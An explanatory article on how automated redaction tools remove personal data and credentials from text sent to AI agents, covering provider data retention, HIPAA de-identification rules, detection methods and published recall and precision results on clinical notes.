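# How reliably automated redaction keeps secrets out of an AI agent's context

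## What redaction is supposed to keep from an AI agent

Automated redaction software finds the sensitive parts of a text and removes or replaces them before anyone else receives it. Researchers have built such software for medical records since the 1990s. Companies now also use it to filter the text that reaches AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps by reading files, running commands and calling other software. An agent's context is all the text the model receives at a step, including instructions, documents, results from other software and earlier turns. The model usually runs on the servers of another company, the provider, which therefore receives everything in the context.

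In an invented support ticket, Ines Moreau, a customer of a software firm, reports that her nightly backup has failed. She gives her phone number and pastes in an error log containing an API key, a string that lets one program log in to another. She says she runs the only veterinary practice on a small island, which she names. She needs the fault fixed by the 14th because a chain is buying the practice, and her staff do not know yet. The firm asks an agent to summarise the ticket for an engineer. Before the ticket reaches the model, a redactor replaces her name with [PERSON_1] and her phone number with [PHONE_NUMBER_1]. The engineer can still work from that version. Whether the redactor also removes the key, the island and the sale depends on what its makers designed it to find.

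### Where the text goes

*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement. A service combines the ticket with instructions for the model, and the redactor works on this combined text, the prompt, just before it is sent. The redactor gives each distinct value its own numbered placeholder, so the model can still tell the customer from a colleague she mentions. The service can put the real names back if the finished summary needs them, so it keeps a list pairing placeholders with people, and that list is as sensitive as the ticket.

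Where redaction happens matters because each prompt is copied to several places. One copy goes to the provider, another to the application's logs, and often a third to a store of traces, the recordings that engineers keep for debugging and evaluation. Redacting the prompt before the call puts placeholders in every copy. If a team redacts only its logs, the provider still receives the original.

If the redactor misses the phone number, the provider will keep it for a while, though probably no one there will read it. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or safety makes it reasonably necessary. Anthropic also deletes most text sent through its API within 30 days, but its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a limit of two years for material that its classifiers flag as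 breaking its usage policy.

Some customers have zero-retention agreements, but these have gaps that matter for agents in particular. OpenAI's dedicated agent endpoint stores its working state until the customer deletes it, and is not eligible for zero retention. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff cannot read this material by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can, for instance after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

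Stored text can also reach readers nobody anticipated when storing it. In January 2026, a US federal judge upheld orders requiring OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT logs to the New York Times and other publishers suing it over copyright. *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, in the ABA Journal, reported that the judge counted OpenAI's de-identification of the logs among the protections for users, so their privacy depended partly on redaction. The orders did not cover business or API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so they would not have covered the software firm's ticket.

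The firm's own engineers can read the agent's logs and traces, and so can any outside company that hosts them. Some agents save notes for later sessions, so a phone number in a note may come up weeks later, when the agent is working for a different employee who had no reason to see the ticket. If the agent sends the error log to an outside diagnostic tool, the tool's operator receives everything in the log, and OpenAI warns that data sent to third-party tool servers falls under those parties' retention policies. The engineer reads the agent's summary and pastes it into the bug tracker, where everyone with access can read it.

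### Four kinds of secret

Moreau's ticket contains four different kinds of sensitive material, and a redactor can do well on one while failing on the others.

Her name and phone number are direct identifiers because each identifies her on its own. To measure how well a redactor removes direct identifiers, someone lists those in a set of documents and counts how many it removed. The redactor has to remove each one completely, since fragments can identify people too. Under US health privacy rules, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) does not accept a patient's initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number as de-identified.

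The island and the occupation are quasi-identifiers, details that single someone out only in combination. The standard example is sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code. HHS cites an estimate that this combination is unique for over half of US residents, while *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an older figure of more than 87%. If the date of birth is reduced to the year and the ZIP code to its first three digits, the share in HHS's guidance falls to about 0.04%. No one can judge whether a quasi-identifier should be redacted by looking at it alone, because the island's name would be harmless in a ticket from one of its many shop assistants. The test has to be how many people still fit the remaining text, given what a reader could look up. Jiang and colleagues argue that text can fail this test even after every listed identifier has been removed.

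Credentials, such as the API key in the log, are strings that grant access. A redactor that removes 99 keys out of 100 still leaves one that works, so an average is a poor measure of how well it protects them. But an organisation can cancel a leaked key, unlike a leaked diagnosis. In August 2025, attackers stole the text of support cases from hundreds of companies, including the internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare, through a chatbot connected to their customer databases. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put secrets in support cases, but some paste in keys and logs anyway. It searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It found no suspicious activity connected with any of them (Cloudflare, 2025). Redacting the text on its way to a model would not have protected these tokens, because the attackers copied the original cases.

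The sale of the practice is confidential content with no fixed format, so a list of names or a pattern of digits won't catch it. Deleting the words "a chain is buying the practice" may not be enough if the text still mentions a deadline on the 14th and staff who must not hear about it. This can be tested by giving a reader the redacted text and asking what they can work out. Whether a sentence needs redacting also changes with time, since the same sentence is harmless the day after the sale is announced.

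A redactor that removed only Moreau's name and phone number would therefore remove every direct identifier, but the provider would still have the key, enough information to find her, and news of the sale.

### How researchers score a redactor

Most published accuracy figures are counts of spans, which are continuous stretches of text marked as sensitive, such as a full name or a date. Before testing a redactor, people read the documents and mark every span they consider sensitive, and the resulting list is the gold standard. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators went through 100 notes from the children's cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital. They took doubtful cases to a cancer specialist and regulatory staff, and ended with 5,322 spans in 97 notes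 and none in the other three.

Suppose a gold standard for a batch of support tickets lists 50 spans. A redactor removes 60 passages, of which 45 match spans on the list and 15 do not.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Sensitive spans found, out of all sensitive spans | 45 / 50 = 90% |
| Miss rate | Sensitive spans left in, out of all sensitive spans | 5 / 50 = 10% |
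| Precision | Removals that were correct, out of all removals | 45 / 60 = 75% |

Recall alone is easy to inflate. A program that deleted every word would have 100% recall but low precision. Palacios and colleagues still treat recall as the main safety measure, because a missed span may breach privacy, while an unnecessary removal only makes the data less useful.

That ranking seems right for a research archive, but unnecessary removals do more harm with an agent, because the model has to act on what is left. Yashwant and colleagues found that a widely used language tool mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person's name, and they had to add a list of exceptions to stop it. Without that list, an agent reading a warehouse worker's CV would have missed one of the worker's skills. If redaction spoils enough tasks, staff will be tempted to switch it off.

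Palacios and colleagues score a redaction as successful when the sensitive text no longer appears in the output, whatever label replaced it, so a date masked as a name still counts. A partly masked span counts as a miss. All misses weigh the same, so a surviving appointment date lowers the score as much as a surviving surname.

### Why the best evidence comes from clinical notes

Far more is known about redaction in hospitals than in offices, largely because US law specifies what to remove. The privacy rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, lists the identifiers, so annotators at different hospitals have roughly the same things to mark. Health information that meets the rule's standard for de-identification no longer counts as protected health information (PHI), and the rule stops restricting its use or disclosure. This creates demand for redaction, because hospitals hold large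 archives of notes that researchers want, and automated removal is the obvious way to release them.

Yashwant and colleagues trace this work to a 1996 system called Scrub, which combined patterns with lists of known names. Research teams later tested their software on shared tasks in public competitions, such as the 2014 i2b2/UTHealth challenge. Confidential business plans have no equivalent. No statute lists what makes a plan secret, and a company is unlikely to release documents about an unannounced merger as test data.

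HIPAA offers two routes to de-identification. Safe Harbor is a checklist of 18 categories, covering the patient and also the patient's relatives, employers and household members. It includes:

- names, phone numbers, email addresses, and account and record numbers;
- places smaller than a state, although the first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover;
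- all parts of a date except the year, and exact ages over 89;
- fingerprints, voice prints and full-face photographs;
- "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code".

That last category is open-ended. Palacios and colleagues read it as covering local shorthand such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, which a redactor built around the familiar categories may miss. The organisation does not have to remove doctors' names. Even after removing everything on the list, it fails the test if it actually knows that what remains could identify someone.

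Safe Harbor applies to free text as well as database fields. HHS requires removal of a listed identifier wherever it appears, provided it is "recognizable as an identifier". Applying that condition takes judgement, as HHS's own examples show. A hospital must remove the detail that a patient is executive vice president of the state university, but if an intake note contains only the words "Newark, NJ", without indicating whether this is the patient's home or the scene of a car accident, the hospital may leave them in.

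The other route, Expert Determination, relies on a judgement about risk instead of a checklist. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that there is only a "very small" risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a person from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. HHS does not set a number for "very small" because the risk depends on the data and who receives them. Some experts put an expiry date on their conclusions because computing power and public data sources change.

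Neither Safe Harbor nor Expert Determination sets an acceptable miss rate. Safe Harbor requires the identifiers to be removed and doesn't allow any percentage to remain. Expert Determination limits the chance of identifying someone, not the share of spans missed, and one missed patient name can matter more than a hundred missed appointment dates. HHS accepts that properly de-identified data carry a "very small" but "not zero" risk of identification. However, it has never set a recall threshold, so a vendor who advertises 99% recall as the HIPAA standard is wrong.

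An expert who clears notes for one research team can ask what that team knows and bind it by contract. An expert clearing the same notes for an agent would have to consider several anticipated recipients: the provider, the companies behind any outside tools, and the readers of the logs. Hospitals can also lawfully send identifiable notes to a model under a contract called a business associate agreement. Palacios and colleagues did this for their tests, on terms that prompts and outputs would be neither retained nor used for training. In that arrangement, the contract protects the patient, and redaction is an additional precaution.

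Under EU law, whether data are personal can also depend on who holds them. EDPS v SRB concerned shareholders' comments passed to the consultancy Deloitte under codes instead of names. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for every person. It also held that the body collecting the data must assess its duty to inform people from its own position, before any transfer. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments agreed in October 2026 to seek to keep the existing definition of personal data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and to add standards for pseudonymisation, but the final law still has to be negotiated.

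## How automated redactors find sensitive text

A redactor first marks the spans of text it will treat as sensitive, then replaces them. Developers can choose from several methods for marking spans, and each fails on different things. Each method can miss something in the invented clinic note below, where "SMH" is local shorthand for a hospital and "x4471" is a phone extension.

```
Pt Hope Lindgren seen today, pain much better.
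Lives with her brother, Tomasz Lindgren.
We hope to repeat the scan on 14 March.
Tomasz is at work until six, on x4471.
Ms Lindgren's old films are still at SMH.
Portal password, as she forgets it: heron-Tuesday-9.
```

### Patterns, checksums and lists

A regular expression, or regex, describes the shape of a string. The regex that Yashwant and colleagues use for US phone numbers matches ten digits, with or without +1, brackets, dots, dashes or spaces. It would match (901) 555-4821 but not x4471. To keep employment dates in CVs, their date pattern matches only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", so it would leave 14 March in the note. A looser pattern for any day and month would remove it. Loosening the phone pattern works less well, because a rule for any four digits would also remove years, and a rule for "x" plus four digits would miss "dial 4471". The password has no particular shape. A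 rule could remove whatever comes right after "password:", but in this note a few other words come first.

Some numbers, though none in the clinic note, have a checksum, a built-in test that software can use to reject false matches. To test a payment card number, software doubles every second digit, working left from the second-to-last, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10. A random string of digits passes one time in ten, so the test rejects about 90% of false matches and keeps every correctly typed card number. Microsoft's open-source redaction toolkit, Presidio, applies checksums to card numbers, international bank account numbers, UK NHS numbers and several national identity numbers, according to the company's *PII entities supported by Presidio*.

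Names have no fixed format either, but a redactor can look them up in a list. "Hope" is both a common first name and an ordinary word, so a search that ignores capitals will remove it from "We hope to repeat the scan". A list of exceptions containing "hope" would prevent that, but it may also leave the patient's first name in place. A list of local hospitals and their abbreviations could catch SMH. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, reports that the recall of deid, an older rule-based program, was 11 points higher with a hospital list on the nursing notes its makers had used to develop it.

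The organisation often already holds a better list. The clinic, for example, knows whose note it is. Yashwant and colleagues take the person's name from the service's own systems and remove it wherever it occurs, along with every part of it at least two characters long. On the clinic note, this rule would remove the patient's name in both forms and her brother's surname, but not "Tomasz". It ignores capitalisation, so it would also remove the verb "hope". If the patient's record listed her next of kin and his work number, a search for those values could remove them too, but the password would stay unless some database held it.

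### Models that label each token

Named entity recognition (NER) models can find names that are on no list. An NER model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and labels each one using the words around it. "Her brother" followed by a capitalised word is good evidence of a name. Many models use BIO tags, where B marks the beginning of a span, I a token inside it, and O a token outside any span:

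| Token | her | brother | , | Tomasz | Lindgren | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | O | O | O | B-PERSON | I-PERSON | O |

The redactor joins each B (beginning) tag to the I (inside) tags that follow it. Without a separate tag for beginnings, two names in a row would merge into one span.

The model calculates a probability for each possible tag, and the redactor can ignore findings below a chosen threshold. Suppose the model gives 0.97 to "Hope Lindgren" as a person, 0.55 to "SMH" as an organisation and 0.25 to "Portal" as an organisation. A threshold of 0.6 leaves "SMH", a hospital, in the text. A threshold of 0.5 removes it, and 0.2 also removes "Portal", an ordinary word. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

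A model can only apply the labels it learned, and those may not match what needs redacting. General NER models typically label people, places, organisations and dates. They have no label for passwords, though one might tag the "Tuesday" in "heron-Tuesday-9" as a date, leaving "heron-[DATE]-9", which is easy to guess. Labels can also cover too much. *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) shows a general English model turning "a 54-year-old female" into "a [DATE] female", which removes an age that a doctor would want. Performance also drops when the text differs from the training data. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) found that an NER redactor trained on English did poorly on Spanish.

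One family of models, GLiNER, takes the labels as input. A developer types "hospital abbreviation", "phone extension" and "password", and the model scores how well each stretch of text fits each label. The redactor treats matches above a threshold as sensitive. Without retraining, it may catch three details in the note that a general NER model may miss. The results depend on how the developer words the labels and sets the threshold. NVIDIA, which publishes a GLiNER model for personal data, recommends validation and human review where the stakes are high. Someone also has to think of each label beforehand, so a redactor looking for passwords may well miss the code to the clinic's back door.

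### Language models that rewrite or list

A large language model can take instructions in ordinary language, including a hospital's own abbreviations. It can also use the meaning of a sentence, for example to infer that a place holding a patient's old films is probably a hospital, even if the text gives only its initials.

Garza and colleagues train models to rewrite the text, replacing sensitive spans with placeholders and copying everything else. But a language model generates its copy token by token, so the copy may not be exact. The model could replace a date correctly but also change "much better" to "improved", or skip a line. Software can catch these errors by comparing the output with the original and rejecting any version that differs outside the placeholders.

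The alternative is to have the model list the sensitive strings and let ordinary software replace them. Burkin's open-source toolkit, DeidSharp, works this way. It sends the model text in chunks of 2,000 characters that overlap by 200, so a name cut off at the end of one chunk appears whole in the next. The prompt includes forty short fictional notes with their correct answers. The model must return a list in a fixed format, giving the text and type of each item.

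For the clinic note, the model's list might contain "Hope Lindgren", "March 14" and "Dr Reyes". The note does not mention a Dr Reyes, and it gives the date as "14 March". DeidSharp searches the original note for each item, marks it wherever it occurs as whole words, and drops any item it cannot find. This removes invented items such as "Dr Reyes", but it can also drop real ones that the model reworded. The search for "March 14" fails, so "14 March" stays in the text unless another detector marks it. A more cautious program could treat every unmatched item as an error and ask the model again.

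A model can also hit its output limit partway through the list of names, and the redactor then treats every name after the cutoff as ordinary text. DeidSharp checks for answers that stop at the limit, splits the request in half and asks again. If the answer still does not fit, DeidSharp stops with an error.

If the language model runs on a provider's servers, the redactor sends the provider the unredacted text. Burkin avoided this by running the model on one workstation, where it took 0.4 seconds per nursing note and 7.5 seconds per discharge summary. A similar problem can arise when an agent calls the redactor as a tool. If the agent has to pass the text to the tool, the text is already in the agent's context, and redaction can protect only whoever receives it afterwards. Saha and colleagues offer their redactor to assistants as a tool through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of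 connecting models to other software.

### Presidio and Privacy Filter

Presidio combines several of these methods. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, it runs a set of recognisers, each looking for one or more types of personal data. Every finding has a type, a start, an end and a confidence score. Some recognisers are regexes, while names are found by an NER model, by default one from the open-source library spaCy. Another component raises a finding's score when a related word appears nearby. For example, nine digits could be a US passport number or a part number, but a passport number is more likely if the word "passport" is beside them.

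Users can set a minimum score, which Microsoft sets to 0 by default. For names, this setting may be less useful than it seems. In the example in Microsoft's *Use Presidio Anonymizer for Pseudonymization of PII data*, all seven names and places score 0.85. A threshold of 0.4, which Yashwant and colleagues chose, would keep all seven detections, and a threshold of 0.9 would discard them all.

Microsoft lists twelve general types of sensitive text that Presidio can detect: people, places, dates and times, phone numbers, email addresses, IP addresses, web addresses, payment cards, international bank account numbers, Bitcoin wallets, medical licences, and a person's nationality, religion or political group. It adds official numbers from eleven countries, such as tax and passport numbers. None of these types covers passwords, API keys or hospital names. Users can add their own recognisers, as Yashwant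 and colleagues had to do for US street addresses, ZIP codes and dates of birth. Presidio also includes a recogniser based on a language model, which Microsoft turns off by default because it needs separate software. On the *Presidio* home page, Microsoft warns that there is "no guarantee that Presidio will find all sensitive information" and advises using other protections as well.

OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter in April as a free download. It is a single model that labels tokens, and it is small enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser. Its tags extend BIO with E for the end of a span and S for a span of one token. Each of its eight categories has four tags, so with O included, the model chooses among 33 labels for every token.

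Choosing the most likely tag for each token separately can produce an invalid sequence. For example, the best tag for "Hope" might be S, a complete one-word name, while the best for "Lindgren" is E, the end of a longer name, but E cannot follow S. Privacy Filter therefore scores whole sequences of tags and picks the best valid one, perhaps B (the start of a longer name) for "Hope" and E for "Lindgren". Users can adjust this step so that the model starts and continues spans more readily, which raises recall but somewhat lowers precision.

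The eight categories are names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, web or IP addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets, the last meaning passwords, API keys and other credentials. Most of the definitions require a link to a private person, so a company's public switchboard number should stay in the text. Users cannot add or redefine a category without further training. Set against the clinic note, the two tools cover different details:

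| Detail | Presidio's built-in types | Privacy Filter's categories |
|---|---|---|
| Hope Lindgren, Tomasz | Person | Private person |
| 14 March | Date or time | Private date, if it identifies someone |
| x4471 | Phone number, though an extension alone may not match | Private phone |
| SMH | None | None |
| heron-Tuesday-9 | None | Secret |

Listing a category means that the tool looks for that kind of text, not that it always finds it. OpenAI tested how much Privacy Filter relies on surrounding words, using invented examples that gave the same kinds of value with and without an explanation. It found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before them, 57% when the phrase came after, and 32% when there was no such phrase. For secrets, the figures were 71%, 42% and 36%. The password in the clinic note, which is labeled with the word "password", should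 therefore be easier to find than a bare password in an error log. OpenAI also says the model may miss initials, identifiers specific to one field, and unfamiliar credential formats.

### Combining detectors

No single method is likely to remove every sensitive detail from the clinic note, but a combination might. A search for known values would catch the patient's name, an NER model would catch her brother's name and the date, a list of hospitals would catch "SMH", and Privacy Filter might catch the password. The simplest way to combine detectors is to replace everything that any of them marked, which is the union of their spans. A detail then survives only if every detector misses it, so recall is at least as high as the best single detector's.

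Precision usually falls, because the detectors agree more on their correct findings than on their mistakes. Two detectors that both find "Hope Lindgren" add one correct span to the union between them. If one wrongly marks "Portal" and the other wrongly marks "films", the union contains both errors. Burkin measured the effect on nursing notes containing 844 sensitive spans:

| Detectors | Recall | Precision |
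|---|---|---|
| NER model trained on clinical notes | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Union of the two | 98.7% | 57.1% |

By these figures, adding the NER model to the language model caught about 26 more sensitive spans, 19 of them places, and led to roughly 500 more unnecessary removals. Most of a nursing note is not sensitive, so even hundreds of unnecessary removals can be a small share of the ordinary text. On a separate set of notes, a combination of the NER model, the language model and patterns removed only 0.57% of the ordinary text.

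An extra detector helps only if it finds sensitive text that the others miss. In Burkin's test, adding pattern matching to the language model did not measurably improve recall. Adding a list of names and places from the US Census caught two or three more sensitive spans but cut precision from 72% to 52%.

Burkin also tried to recover precision by having the language model review the findings. When it could reject any of the clinical NER model's spans, precision rose by almost 19 points, but it rejected real hospital and ward names. When it could no longer reject places and organisations, precision rose by about 12 points and only two sensitive spans were lost. When it reviewed its own findings, it rejected about a quarter of the sensitive spans it had just found, and precision rose by only 3 points. On this evidence, a language model is useful for reviewing another detector's findings if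 there are limits on what it can reject, but it should not be allowed to reject its own.

Combining detectors' results can also leave sensitive text unredacted when their spans overlap. Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* gives the example "I'm George Washington Square Park", where one detector marks "George Washington" as a person and another marks "Washington Square Park" as a place. Presidio replaces both with a person placeholder followed by a place placeholder. Yashwant and colleagues' code skips any span that overlaps one it has already accepted, so it would leave "Square Park" in the text.

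### Failing closed

If a detector crashes, a badly designed redactor may treat the document as clean and send it on, which engineers call failing open. A redactor that fails closed sends nothing when part of it breaks. DeidSharp fails closed by stopping the whole run if any detector has an error. It also searches the finished text for known identifiers and blocks the text if one remains, though Burkin did not test this check.

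As a compromise, Yashwant and colleagues suggest falling back on regexes and known values if the NER model will not load. This leaks some names, but fewer than no redaction would. The agent can keep working, but people may not notice that redaction has become weaker, whereas failing closed halts the task, which staff will notice. The fallback seems defensible only if it triggers an alert and a few leaked names would be tolerable in the text. Neither approach helps when a detector runs normally but misses a name such as Tomasz, because no error occurs.

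### From spans to placeholders

Once it has the spans, a redactor can delete them or replace them with labels or realistic fakes, known as surrogates. It can also encrypt them, so that someone with the key can restore them. Hashing, which turns each value into a fixed code, is weak for short values because anyone can hash all 10,000 four-digit extensions and see which result matches. NAV, Norway's labour and welfare agency, advises against random fake names in patient records and court cases because they change what the sentences mean. NAV also describes generalisation, such as replacing a town's name with "town in Norway".

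By default, Presidio replaces every name with the same label, <PERSON>. In the clinic note, <PERSON> would then live with <PERSON>, and an agent could no longer tell whose films were at the hospital. Numbered placeholders keep the people apart:

```
Pt [PERSON_1] seen today, pain much better.
Lives with her brother, [PERSON_2].
We hope to repeat the scan on [DATE_1].
[PERSON_2] is at work until six, on [PHONE_1].
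Ms [PERSON_1]'s old films are still at [HOSPITAL_1].
Portal password, as she forgets it: [SECRET_1].
```

To produce this version, the redactor has to work out which strings refer to the same person. Yashwant and colleagues' design gives each distinct string its own number, so "Hope Lindgren", "Lindgren", "Tomasz Lindgren" and "Tomasz" would get four numbers, and the agent would see four people instead of two.

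NAV suggests comparing strings by their longest common subsequence, the longest sequence of characters that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps. If it is long enough, the redactor treats the two strings as the same person. This works for "Lilian Trosterud" and "L. Trosterud" but goes wrong with families. For example, a patient called "Hope Lindgren" may also appear as "Ms Lindgren" and have a brother called "Tomasz Lindgren". Her two names share nine characters, counting the space, while her full name shares ten with her brother's because both first names contain an "o". Any threshold that matches her two names will therefore also merge her with her brother. NAV also suggests using a coreference model, which is trained to work out which expressions refer to the same thing and can use clues such as "her brother".

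The redactor also has to use the same placeholder for a person in every document. In Microsoft's worked example, which numbers people from <PERSON_0>, the redactor looks up each name in its stored list of placeholders. Microsoft warns that processes running at the same time must share this list. If two copies of the redactor each start their own list, <PERSON_0> may stand for Hope Lindgren in one file and someone else in the next. An agent that reads both files could then attribute one patient's history to the other.

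## How much redactors miss in clinical notes

Researchers have long compared redactors on notes from the 2014 i2b2/UTHealth challenge. The organisers released 1,304 records of 296 diabetic patients, with realistic fakes in place of the real identifiers, and ten teams entered software. The best entry reached an F1 score of 0.936, and only three of the ten teams scored above 0.90, according to *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (Yogarajan, Mayo and Pfahringer, 2018). F1 combines precision and recall into one number, closer to the lower of the two. For example, a redactor with 90% recall and 75% precision scores 0.82.

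An overall score mainly reflects the most common identifiers. The winning entry scored at least 0.94 on dates, ages, contact details and names, but only 0.69 on professions. According to the counts in *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records*, professions made up less than 2% of the spans in the test notes and dates made up 43%, so the low score on professions hardly affected the entry's overall score. The winning team found that its software made 1,161 errors, about 70% of which were spans it had missed completely.

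### Language models on newer notes

The i2b2 notes are more than a decade old and cover a narrow group of patients. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) built a broader test set from Stanford's hospital records, with 1,381 notes and 10,229 sensitive spans. They used software to pick notes covering a wide range of ages, races, note types and lengths, because a random sample would have contained mostly common kinds of note. A language model marked likely identifiers, two people checked each note independently, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. The team then replaced the identifiers with fake ones and left the clinical text unchanged.

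Four language models received the same instructions to list the sensitive text. All four date from 2025, so current models may do better. A span counted as found if the model's answer covered at least 80% of its characters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, each with a macro-averaged recall of 90%. A macro average is the mean of the recall for each category, so the 82 web and email addresses in SHIELD count as much as the 3,547 dates. A micro average, which pools all the spans, gives about 94% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

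Running that model over Stanford's whole archive would cost roughly $694,000, by the team's estimate, and would send every note to Google's servers. As an alternative, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash label about 13,000 other notes and trained a much smaller model, DeBERTa v3, to reproduce the labels. The small model runs on an ordinary workstation inside the hospital. It found 88% of all spans, at 89% precision, but had lower recall than Gemini in every category:

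| Category | Spans | Recall, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Recall, small local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 3,547 | 98% | 94% |
| Doctors' names | 2,598 | 96% | 90% |
| Patients' names | 1,031 | 95% | 88% |
| Hospitals | 922 | 88% | 79% |
| ID numbers | 728 | 95% | 90% |
| Phone numbers | 513 | 95% | 85% |
| Other locations | 445 | 66% | 55% |
| Ages | 363 | 90% | 78% |
| Web and email addresses | 82 | 82% | 67% |

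The drop for patients' names raises the miss rate from 5% to 12%. A hospital that chose the local model to keep its notes in-house would leave more than twice as many patients' names in the text. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on who reads the redacted notes. Missed names reach only hospital staff if the redacted notes also stay in-house, but if the hospital passes them to an outside agent, the agent's provider receives the missed names, though never the original notes.

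The hospital category also had the most unnecessary removals. Half of what Gemini 2.5 Pro marked as a hospital, and a third of what Gemini 2.5 Flash did, matched no hospital in the gold standard.

### One comparison of several tools

Burkin compared the DeidSharp toolkit with five freely available redactors on the same notes with the same scoring program. Two of them, deid and Philter, rely on rules and word lists. The Stanford/Penn de-identifier is an NER model for clinical text, and the other two are a GLiNER model and OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The test used 1,307 intensive care nursing notes containing 889 sensitive spans, and 494 discharge summaries containing 29,023 sensitive spans. A span counted as found if the tool marked any part of it.

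| Redactor | Nursing notes: recall | Nursing notes: precision | Discharge summaries: recall | Discharge summaries: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeidSharp: patterns, NER and language model | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| DeidSharp: patterns and language model | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| DeidSharp: patterns, name lists and NER | 88.3% | 43.0% | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| deid, with its own lists | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
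| Stanford/Penn | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |
| Philter | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| GLiNER | 76.8% | 11.1% | 61.7% | 56.7% |
| Privacy Filter | 32.9% | 59.2% | 28.8% | 96.4% |

On the nursing notes, the fullest version of DeidSharp missed 10 of 889 spans, deid missed 24 and Stanford/Penn missed 35. The deid program did surprisingly well for 2008 software, but its makers developed it on these notes and gave it lists of names and places from them. Without those lists, it missed 3.9%. With the lists, the difference between deid and DeidSharp could be due to chance.

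On the nursing notes, Philter made about 14 unnecessary removals for every correct one. An agent using its output to summarise a patient's night would be missing 7.8% of the characters in the ordinary text, compared with 0.57% with the fullest version of DeidSharp.

Philter had the best recall on the discharge summaries, partly because the scoring rule counted a span as caught if any part of it was redacted. Philter touched 99.4% of the spans but covered only 83% of the sensitive characters, while the fullest DeidSharp version covered 97%. Philter must therefore have left parts of many identifiers in the text, such as half of an address.

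Stanford/Penn's poor result on the discharge summaries has more to do with how Burkin prepared them. The hospital that released them had already replaced every identifier it found with a blank. Burkin filled the blanks with invented details, using rules that guessed from the context what each blank had stood for. A blank after "Dr.", for example, got a surname. Many blanks fitted no rule. Burkin checked 100 of these, found that every one had stood for a name, and gave each remaining blank a first name or a surname.

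These generated names make up 44% of the sensitive spans in the summaries. Stanford/Penn found 41% of them, while the fullest DeidSharp version found 89%. Both tools found more than 99% of all the other spans. So the gap of more than 20 points between the tools comes almost entirely from names that Burkin's software put into the text. A first name alone where the original had a full name could mislead a model that relies on the surrounding words. Stanford/Penn's 73.8% is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on real discharge summaries.

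The comparison also favours DeidSharp in other ways. Burkin had an AI assistant write the examples in DeidSharp's prompt based on what the tool had missed in other notes from the nursing collection, but ran the rival tools in their default or published configurations, with no tuning on these notes. Burkin also ran Stanford/Penn without the rule-based component that its makers normally combine it with. Burkin committed in advance to four comparisons with Stanford/Penn, and DeidSharp performed as predicted in all four, but Burkin had seen earlier results on the same notes before making that commitment.

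Privacy Filter's low recall on nursing notes is a good reason not to rely on its default settings for medical notes, but it is little guide to the tool's accuracy on emails or support tickets. OpenAI made Privacy Filter for general text, and it has no category for hospitals. In a set of 1,051 invented search queries, it found 70% of the sensitive spans, a much higher share than in the nursing notes. GLiNER's recall also rose on those queries, to 99%. The clipped style of the notes probably explains part of the difference.

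Burkin ran DeidSharp's patterns alone on the half of the nursing notes used for development. The patterns found 25.7% of the sensitive spans, while the language model found 95.6%. Most identifying details in these notes evidently have no fixed format that a pattern could match.

Larger language models also caught more identifiers. With the same patterns, name lists and prompt, the smallest version of Google's Gemma 4 that Burkin tried brought recall to 88.6%, a mid-sized one to 93.4% and the largest to 96.8%. A clinic whose computer can run only the smallest version would miss more than three times as many identifiers as one that can run the largest.

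Having the language model review its own findings cut recall from 95.7% to 71.1%, so it missed almost seven times as many identifiers. This happened even though its instructions were to keep any finding it was unsure about.

### Accuracy lost between hospitals

A redactor usually does worse on notes unlike those its makers used to build it. In a 2016 challenge, teams first ran their existing systems unchanged on psychiatric notes. Yogarajan and colleagues report that the best F1 score was 0.80, the fifth best 0.53 and the seventh best 0.19. After the teams trained their systems on psychiatric notes, the best score rose to 0.91. Psychiatric notes contain more personal detail than most, so some of the initial drop may have come from harder text, but training on similar notes recovered much of it.

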